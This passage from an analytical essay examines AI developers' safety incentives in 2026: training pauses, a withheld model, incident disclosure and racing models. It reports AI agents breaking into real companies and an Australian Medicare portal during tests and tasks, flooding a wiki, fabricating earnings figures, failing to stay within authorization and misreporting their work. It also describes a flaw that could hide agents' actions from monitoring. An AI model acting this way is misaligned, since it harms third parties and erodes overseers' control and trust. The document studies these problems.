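Other motives may have played a part. Cooperation is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI did not make its August pause conditional on what rivals did. Fear of the law is harder to rule out, because breaking into another company's computers is illegal and the developers were already under scrutiny. The companies may also have wanted to look responsible. Business Standard observes that safety has become part of how AI companies present their products. Ramos suspects that Anthropic's chief executive may have called for slower development in September to forestall regulation. A short, well-publicised pause could have the same purpose.

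The year's events also support the worry that leaders misjudge the odds. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, the internal use of frontier models and the largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Then models escaped during an evaluation. OpenAI tightened its security in August, but a model still got onto the internet in September. The company did not find these weaknesses before the incidents, even though it had strong reasons to.

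The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

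OpenAI changed its behaviour each time it learned of a failure. A near miss can correct a leader's estimate of the risk before a disaster happens, but only if small accidents come first and someone notices them.

### The model OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched that month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

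A model that exceeds its instructions could contribute to a disaster, especially if it is good at hacking, but it is also a bad product. A company that asks an agent to tidy up its customer database doesn't want the agent to delete the accounts, and it wants an honest report afterwards. OpenAI therefore had an ordinary commercial reason to hold the model back, so the decision is weak evidence that a developer will restrain itself for fear of a catastrophe.

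It is hard to say how much the decision hurt OpenAI. While its customers waited, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on that index at release, ahead of Google's model at 60 but behind Anthropic's at 65. OpenAI also charged 20% less per unit of text than it had for the previous Astra.

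In late September, reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion, but in October the figure was revised to about $50 billion, without a sudden loss of customers. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes part of the revision to different accounting. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile account of the company's finances, says the higher figure had included partners' gross revenue. The measure is also partly a forecast, because OpenAI adds its revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use, according to the Hindustan Times.

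Actual revenue rose by roughly half in the third quarter, to about $10 billion, according to Blake. That quarter included the break-in and both training pauses. Some customers may have left because of the break-in, but new business more than made up for any lost revenue. Any such loss is hard to detect because GPT-6 came out in September and sold well.

Growth then stopped, and annualised revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion and a shortfall of about $1 billion a month. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the main reason was the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2. They did not blame the decision to withhold GPT-6.1. Releasing it in October might have kept some customers from trying a rival's model, but it might also have driven businesses away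 if the model had done things they never authorised.

Business spending can shift quickly between AI developers. Freedom Bunker cites a Wall Street Journal chart comparing what businesses spend on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell back to the mid-30s. A developer considering a long delay has to weigh losses on this scale, which arrive within weeks, against the chance of preventing a disaster that may never happen.

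Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, is a more recent case. A model that could break common encryption would endanger its developer's own weights and bank accounts as well as everyone else's, so the developer should want to be careful. In December the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research in this field and to keep any further work within a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed in Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026). If the companies comply, both their own exposure and government pressure could explain it. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if the companies still held back after the agency withdrew its request.

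## Harms the public does not learn of

A developer loses customers over a harm only if those customers hear about it. Users noticed within a day that ChatGPT had started flattering them, and anyone on X could see how Grok was altering people's photographs. In other cases, only the developer knows about the harm at first, and sometimes even the developer doesn't know. The developer then faces consequences only if it discloses the harm or someone else discovers it.

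### Why a firm might own up

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that firms will reveal bad news about themselves even if no rule requires it (Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*). They assume that a seller knows how good its product is, can prove this at no cost, and may keep quiet but can't lie. They also assume that buyers know the seller is in this position.

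Suppose five companies hold test reports that score their products 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers pay what they think a product's score is. If no company publishes its report, buyers pay the average, 3, for each product. The companies with a 4 and a 5 can get more by publishing, so they do. Buyers then know that the remaining products scored 1, 2 or 3, and pay 2 for each. The company with a 3 therefore publishes, which lowers the price of the last two products to 1.5, so the company with a 2 publishes as well. Buyers can then infer that the remaining company's product scored 1.

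The argument depends on buyers knowing that every company has a report. With AI incidents, most companies may have nothing to report, and a company can't easily prove that nothing happened. Suppose customers value a developer at 100 if its AI agents have never broken into anyone's computers and at 70 if they have, and think this has happened to one developer in ten. If the guilty keep quiet, a silent developer is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97 to customers. One that confesses is worth 70. Customers who have never heard of such break-ins will value silent developers at the full 100. (The accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed a similar problem in 1985, in which investors don't know whether a manager has any news to withhold.)

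### The cost of getting caught

A company that hides an incident also risks a second scandal about the hiding. Let K be the extra loss if that happens, and let p now be the chance that others discover an incident the developer has kept quiet about. Confessing costs C for certain. Silence costs C + K with probability p, and otherwise nothing. The developer does better to disclose if

p(C + K) > C.

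Suppose an incident costs the developer C = 30 if it is disclosed, and an extra K = 60 if the developer hides it and is found out. If the probability of being found out, p, is 0.2, silence costs 0.2 × 90 = 18 on average, which is less than the cost of disclosing. If p is 0.5, silence costs 45 on average, so disclosure is cheaper. Disclosure becomes the cheaper choice once p passes one third. If p stays at 0.2, disclosure is cheaper only if K exceeds 120, four times the cost of the incident itself.

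Being able to hide a harm also affects whether the developer takes the risk. It would refuse any gain below 30 if it knew it would have to disclose the harm, but it will accept any gain above 18 if it expects to hide the harm at p = 0.2.

This assumes that the developer knows what happened. If it never checks its records, it has hidden nothing, and people might not impose the concealment penalty K. At p = 0.5, a developer that doesn't check loses 0.5 × 30 = 15 on average, half of what it would lose by finding the incident and confessing. A heavier penalty for concealment can therefore make a developer less willing to look for incidents. It still has a reason to look, because it can't repair a fault it doesn't know about, and the next incident may be worse.

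### Four break-ins

In the summer of 2026, four developers had to decide what to do about agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Three of the cases came from tests run by Irregular, a security firm, in which a model had to break into a simulated company and find hidden information. The model should have had no internet access, but it did, and it attacked real companies.

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July because OpenAI, a rival, had disclosed two days earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found three incidents by 24 July, the earliest from April, in a review that covered 141,006 test runs. In the most serious one, Claude got into a company's database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published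 a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July, and the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. It told the public on 30 July.

Irregular hadn't known about the open connection either, so it probably learned of it from Anthropic. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. One of them was Meta. On 5 August the news site The Information reported that a Meta model had broken into a company and altered its systems, and Meta confirmed a break-in later that day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Meta was still investigating and promised a full account, as Gold (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during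 testing*. Meta may have meant to disclose the incident anyway, but the press report determined when it did.

Google learned from Irregular that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and used login details from public repositories in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the target as real. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google told the three businesses and the federal authorities. It told the public only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked. Google's explanation was that no harm had been done, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). It compared the break-ins to a bug bounty, in which companies reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. Jack Cable, head of the security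 company Corridor, objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks.

The fourth case began with a research task rather than a hacking test. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw the message the next afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September. He made the case public on 24 September, Australian time, and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks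 Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

| Developer | Break-in | Developer knew | Public knew | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Its own review, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face |
| Meta | Date not given in the first reports | Late July | 5 August | A report in The Information |
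| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | Questions from the Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI (Medicare) | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | The Australian government, after OpenAI's email |

Anthropic published six days after it found the incidents. Google waited about seven weeks, and disclosure in the Medicare case took at least six weeks. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face seems to have set off the first three cases. It led Anthropic to search, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular alerted Meta and Google. One company's disclosure thus made the other companies' incidents more likely to become public.

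Google's explanation is hard to reconcile with the inequality. If the break-ins were as harmless as Google says, C was small, which makes disclosure more attractive. With C = 5 and K = 60, a developer should disclose once p passes 8%. By late July, Irregular, the three victims and some federal officials all knew or were about to know. Google may have thought that K was small too, because nobody would mind hearing about a harmless incident late, or it may not have made the calculation at all.

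In the Medicare case, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. If the chance of discovery was that low, a company that cared only about its reputation should have kept quiet. Fear of the law, or a belief that disclosure was right, could explain why OpenAI didn't. It may also have thought that the breach would come out anyway. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Any of them could talk. Kwon said that the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it should have told the people affected much sooner.

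Victims do not always want publicity either. The head of information security at Services Australia told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. He had good reason, since the agency was still repairing the flaw and an early announcement might have shown other hackers where to look. But publicity can also embarrass an organisation that failed to notice a break-in. If both the developer and the victim prefer silence, customers are unlikely to hear from either.

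### Harms without a date or a culprit

A break-in leaves a record, so Services Australia could search its logs once it knew what to look for. A slow harm that affects many people slightly may leave no evidence that an outsider would recognise.

Suppose that heavy use of a chatbot raises a person's chance of a mental breakdown from 10 in 10,000 a year to 11. A doctor with a few hundred patients would never notice. A researcher who followed 100,000 heavy users would expect 110 breakdowns instead of 100, but chance alone often moves such a count by ten. Among 10 million heavy users there would be 11,000 instead of 10,000, a difference far too large to be chance. At that scale, the chatbot would be harming a thousand people a year. The developer may be the only one with records of so many users, but it would still have to find out who fell ill and whether the chatbot was the cause.

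Tracing the harm to one model is harder still. Many people use several chatbots, and an app may not tell them which company's model it runs on. Developers replace their models every few months, so if a harm takes two years to appear, the model that caused it may no longer exist. If the public blames AI in general, the developer responsible shares the loss with careful developers.

Sometimes the user can't detect the harm while it is happening. In one case OpenAI published, a model couldn't find the earnings figures a user wanted, so it made them up and presented them as coming from the requested source. A user who believed the figures would have had no reason to complain.

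Developers can look for such harms themselves. OpenAI has AI models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user's mood got worse. The models then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. This is a good use of records that only OpenAI has, but the harms it finds may be ones that no outsider could discover, and OpenAI could keep those secret with the least risk of exposure.

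### Who else can find out

Employees are often the first to know about an incident. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of telling a reporter or an official, independently of the others. If n people know, then p = 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten people and 45% for thirty. A developer with C = 30 and K = 60 should therefore keep quiet if ten people know and disclose if thirty do. Real employees don't decide independently, since they talk to one another and fear the same legal action. A company can also lower p by telling fewer people, but then fewer people can work on the problem.

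Money can also keep employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites staff to report worries about AI safety and counts retaliation as misconduct. Such a policy helps the company's leaders learn about a problem in time, but it doesn't by itself inform anyone outside the company. California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers legal protection that does not depend on their employer's goodwill.

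Outside evaluators can also raise p, depending on whom they tell. Irregular informed the developers, who are its clients, and did not name the companies that Gemini broke into. Researchers who don't work for a developer can publish what they like. In September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported that it had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The group could investigate because the wiki was public and kept an edit history, from which it reconstructed deleted pages. Outside researchers can see the records of a private test only if the developer agrees. Anthropic was negotiating that kind of access with METR,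 including to all the transcripts of its three incidents.

Databases of AI incidents are of limited help in uncovering secret harms because they mostly collect what is already public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor whose entry on break-ins by Anthropic's models, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), came a month after the company's own announcement. Another entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), relies on a press article. A database can still show that ten scattered complaints concern the same model, so it is more useful for harms spread across many people than for a single break-in that nobody has reported.

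### OpenAI's regular reports

On 16 September OpenAI promised to report misbehaviour by its models regularly and published six cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Any employee can now flag a case and, if overruled, take it to senior leaders. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The oldest of the six cases dated from the previous October, so meeting these deadlines would be a large improvement.

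The promise also raises K, since a company that makes it and then hides an incident will look worse than one that never promised anything. But OpenAI still decides what to publish. The slower track is for complex cases, which will often involve third parties, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* points out that it has no fixed timetable. Some delay is reasonable when a victim has a flaw to repair, but the public then has no date to hold the company to in the cases where a model has harmed an outsider.

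OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least five weeks when it published the six cases, but left the breach out. An aide to the Australian minister read about the new deadlines and asked whether they applied to the breach, because her office didn't know whether OpenAI was about to announce it.

### Does honesty pay?

Developers that look for incidents and disclose them may lose more from publicity than those that don't. Suppose two developers have the same hidden fault, with C = 30 and p = 0.2. The first searches its records, finds an incident, publishes it and loses 30. The second never looks and loses 6 on average (0.2 × 30). Some of the first developer's customers may also move to the second. Searching is expensive too. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing possible incidents.

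An honest developer can reduce the damage by publishing its own account. Anthropic's announcement pointed out that its newest model had stopped once it realised it was attacking a real system, and that OpenAI's models, unlike Claude, had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. It also said that Anthropic had checked 141,006 runs. Six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, and a careful customer can compare that rate with another company's. OpenAI's six reports don't allow this comparison, and the company warned against using them to measure how often its models misbehave. Customers who only count published incidents will favour the developer that checked the least, because it will have found fewer incidents to publish.

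The handicap should shrink as more developers confess. In the earlier example, customers who think one developer in ten has had a break-in value a silent one at 97, and with K = 60 silence is the better choice until the chance of exposure, p, reaches about 31%. If they come to think nine in ten have had one, they value a silent developer at only 73, while one that confesses is still worth 70. A 5% chance of exposure is then enough to make confession the better choice. This is close to the situation Grossman and Milgrom described, but the first developers to confess bear most of the losses in reaching it. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted to break-ins, but Google still waited for a reporter to ask.

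A rule that made every developer search for harms and report them would remove most of the disadvantage for those that already do. Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome them. A company that already discloses has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same. But a duty to report doesn't necessarily inform customers. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that those reports go to regulators, not the public. Thousands of agents' posts on an abandoned wiki also don't clearly fit any of the Code's categories.

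## Restraint when rivals do not hold back

A developer that publishes its incidents can lose customers to one that never looks for any. Longer testing and later releases carry a similar risk, because rivals can use the time to get ahead. The claim that safe products are good business is supposed to hold whatever rivals do, so it fails if a developer would be careful only when it had no competition.

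Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, analysed this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A company that is certain to be first will invest in safety to the extent that customers, courts and regulators reward it. If several companies are racing and the winner gains most, each has a reason to move money from safety to speed. When one does, the others fall behind and have a reason to do the same. They end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems. This is a collective action problem because every company would be better off if all stayed careful, but each expects to gain by being careless.

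Drug companies also gain from launching early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her co-authors think this is because regulation, liability and the market make established industries pay for more of their failures. They concede that being first may not matter much in AI, since a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

### What would make care pay

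The fishing-boat numbers can illustrate their argument. Two companies earn 3 each if both are careful and 2 each if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns 1 and its careless rival earns 4, so carelessness always pays. Now let customers punish a careless company when a careful one is available, so that it earns 2.5 instead of 4. If t is the chance that the rival will be careful, care pays when

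3t + 1(1 − t) > 2.5t + 2(1 − t),

which is true if t is above two-thirds. Askell and her co-authors list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each changes one number in this inequality:

- **High trust:** t is higher.
- **Shared upside:** the companies earn more than 3 when both are careful.
- **Low exposure:** a company that is careful alone earns more than 1.
- **Low advantage:** a company that exploits a careful rival earns less than 2.5.
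- **Shared downside:** the companies earn less than 2 when both are careless.

If a company earned 1.5 for being careful when its rival was not, for example, being careful would be its better choice once t passed one half. If it earned more than 2, being careful would be its better choice however little it trusted its rival. A moderate market reward for safety therefore makes cooperation easier, but only a large one produces a coincidence of interest.

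### Three labs and one prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much racing speeds up AI developers. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates the engineering of new models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research into stronger models. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that slows down does its later work with more of it. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% stretches the period from 18 months to only about 22.

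The labs have two reasons to hurry. They prefer to be paid sooner, so Gan discounts later payoffs by 0.25% a month, and they compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level. The reason to slow down is that a catastrophe at any lab would leave all three with nothing. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, although the labs also spend longer at each level.

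When the three labs are level, a lab that delays alone for one more month loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. If all three labs delayed for that month, everyone's chance of escaping catastrophe would rise by some percentage V, but one lab's delay achieves only a third of that. The lab therefore waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least 8.25%. If a common rule delays all three, nobody's odds of winning the prize change, so the delay is worthwhile once V reaches 0.25%.

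In general, a racing lab accepts the delay only if V is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength with which an early finish improves a lab's odds, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = ½, this is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

| | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
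|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that delays the finish by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set κ so that racing labs would choose to use half their computing power for research. The model's result, the 69 months, therefore shows how far a common rule would slow labs if they were racing for these reasons, but it can't show that real labs are racing. The rule maximises the labs' joint payoff without counting what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

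The answer also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The racing threshold for V is then 7 times the threshold under the common rule, instead of 33 times. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though not specifically for a takeoff at full speed. Below about 12%, no value of κ would lead the labs to choose the assumed research share. Gan assumes that safety knowledge builds up with time. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

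Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first has to count all the danger its own research adds, removing the prize closes only the last 39%. The prize and the labs' failure to count all of that danger strengthen each other's effects, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the extra danger.

### One lab slows down alone

Suppose one lab adopts the pace of the common rule and its two rivals remain free to choose. The rivals slow only from 50% research to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. The rivals slow a little because each is now more likely to win the prize and gains less from another month's lead.

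By Gan's formulas, the careful lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize would drop from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff would fall by roughly a fifth, even though its chance of escaping catastrophe would rise from 25% to 43%. If all three labs slowed down, each one's expected payoff would more than triple. But a lab that then secretly raised its research share to 3% could gain about another 70%. The labs are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and a voluntary promise to keep to the common pace would not hold.

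Spending more on safety reduces the risk of catastrophe much less if labs keep racing. If every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share to 75%, leaving no computing power for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the pace.

In Gan's model, labs choose their pace once, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up. Other economists have dropped this assumption. Labs in the model also earn nothing from customers during development, which matters for the argument that safety attracts customers.

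### When a slowdown can last

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily as researchers learn to control more capable systems. A disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at any time, but only while the leading company is above the threshold.

Suppose the threshold rises at half of the companies' top speed. A unit of progress raises a company's own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. A company that races makes half a unit more progress per period than one that keeps pace with safety. If both race, each gains 2 × ½ from its own progress and loses 1 × ½ from its rival's, for a net gain of 0.5. But a company that slows down while its rival races gives up 2 × ½ = 1.

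These two cutoffs divide the hazard from racing into three ranges. Below 0.5, both companies race and no lasting slowdown is possible. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, because a company does best to race if its rival always will and to hold back if its rival will too. Above 1, racing breaks down, because a company would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does. Faster progress in safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes a slowdown easier to sustain.

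In the middle range, the companies can sustain a slowdown as the two navies can. Both hold back until one speeds up, and then both race permanently. This works only if each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if companies can hide new models for long enough before deploying them, a company that cheats builds too large a lead before its rival responds, and the slowdown fails. Real developers do use new models internally before releasing them.

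Companies also have to believe that their rivals will respond sensibly. In a related model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each company can stop only once, for good, and suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because each company may then prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

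### How people play a race

Real people may not calculate like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race online in pairs. Each ran a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also immediately earned 2.4 points rather than 1 against a rival who chose safe development, and 2 rather than 0.6 against one who chose unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

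Anyone who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. Before the experiment, the researchers registered predictions that players would be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development about equally often at both levels. The researchers later added a 10% level, but from the second round on, the rate of unsafe choices at 60% and at 90% did not differ significantly from the rate at 10%.

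The payoffs may help to explain the first failure. If both players are safe for nine rounds, each earns 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize and ends with 110.4 points. The risk of losing all these points is a ninth of the maximum risk, or about 7% in one group and 10% in the other. The expected result is therefore 103 or 99 points, far more than 59.

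The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players tended to turn unsafe after their rival had done so. For players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves.

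The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. Also, a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the careful company too. The experiment is therefore evidence that people respond to a rival's carelessness with their own, but weaker evidence that they would do so when everyone's survival is at stake.

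### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' own policies also depend on what rivals do. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It removed that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

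OpenAI had already made a similar provision in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

Both provisions look like cooperation, but a leader acting from conviction might also see little point in holding back once a rival has gone ahead, as in the earlier example of the withheld model. Whatever the motive, these policies make restraint depend on what rivals do.

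In the same month that it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms and kept refusing after OpenAI had signed. One difference between the two decisions is that refusing the terms put contracts and customers at risk but still let Anthropic build stronger models. A pause would have stopped that work while its rivals continued.

The heads of frontier AI companies say they would rather slow down together. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal.

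By September, Amodei was publicly calling for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries with their governments' help, and agreements with authoritarian states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

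Evaluators with desks and company laptops can find a great deal without slowing a company down much. A limit on speed, which would hold a company back more, was left to joint action. A company in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model would behave this way. OpenAI's training pauses that summer and autumn show that a developer will also stop alone, but those pauses lasted only weeks.

Critics see commercial self-interest in calls for a slowdown. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would burden newcomers far more than established companies.

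Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on its form. A limit on how fast anyone may improve preserves the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader stops when it gets too far ahead of the safety threshold and loses its lead while it waits for its rival to catch up. Amodei has asked for limits on the rate of progress, which would suit Anthropic. He has also asked for rules that keep capabilities in balance with safety, and these might not suit it. His willingness to let rivals catch up would be better evidence of his motives than his calls for a slowdown.

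A joint slowdown also needs government support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. A developer that expects either country's companies to keep racing has less reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down.

### Can a careful company win the race?

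Anthropic has long argued that rivalry can also promote safety. In his essay, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially, so others have to compete on safety too. Some evidence supports this. Other developers followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and Altman matched the promise on evaluators within days. Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly during 2026 while it was known for caution.

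Staff can add to the pressure for restraint. The Los Angeles Times notes that the industry's leaders called for a slowdown after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. A company that frightens its best engineers may lose them to a more careful rival and fall behind, in which case being safer would also help it move faster.

Gan's model leaves this out because the labs' payoffs don't depend on customers or staff. But it can be used to estimate how much they would have to reward caution. If the other labs keep to the common rule's pace, a lab that finishes a month after them loses 2.75% of its expected payoff and regains less than 0.1% from the lower risk of catastrophe. Customers and staff would have to make up the remaining 2.7% for every month of delay. For a company worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, that is about $54 billion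 a month. The amount would be smaller if the contest for the prize were weaker.

Customers want an AI agent that doesn't delete their files, and a developer that makes one can charge more for it. They are unlikely to pay as much extra for a model that is released later, because they also want the next model soon. Business spending moved sharply towards OpenAI within weeks of GPT-6's release. A race to the top is therefore plausible for features that make a product more reliable, but much less plausible for the pace of development, because the benefits of waiting go mostly to people who aren't the developer's customers.

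Amodei's appeal for a joint limit counts against the stronger claim that customers and staff reward a slower pace enough to make it profitable. If they did, Anthropic could slow down by itself and its rivals would have to follow, so it would not need a joint limit.

### Two models with restricted access

Developers sometimes withhold a capability that rivals may soon offer. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, off general sale and gave access to selected organisations that could use it to repair software. In September OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra widely but made the general version refuse advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group access to the model's full abilities. These cases resemble the earlier example of a developer that holds back a model for three months while software makers fix flaws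 in their products.

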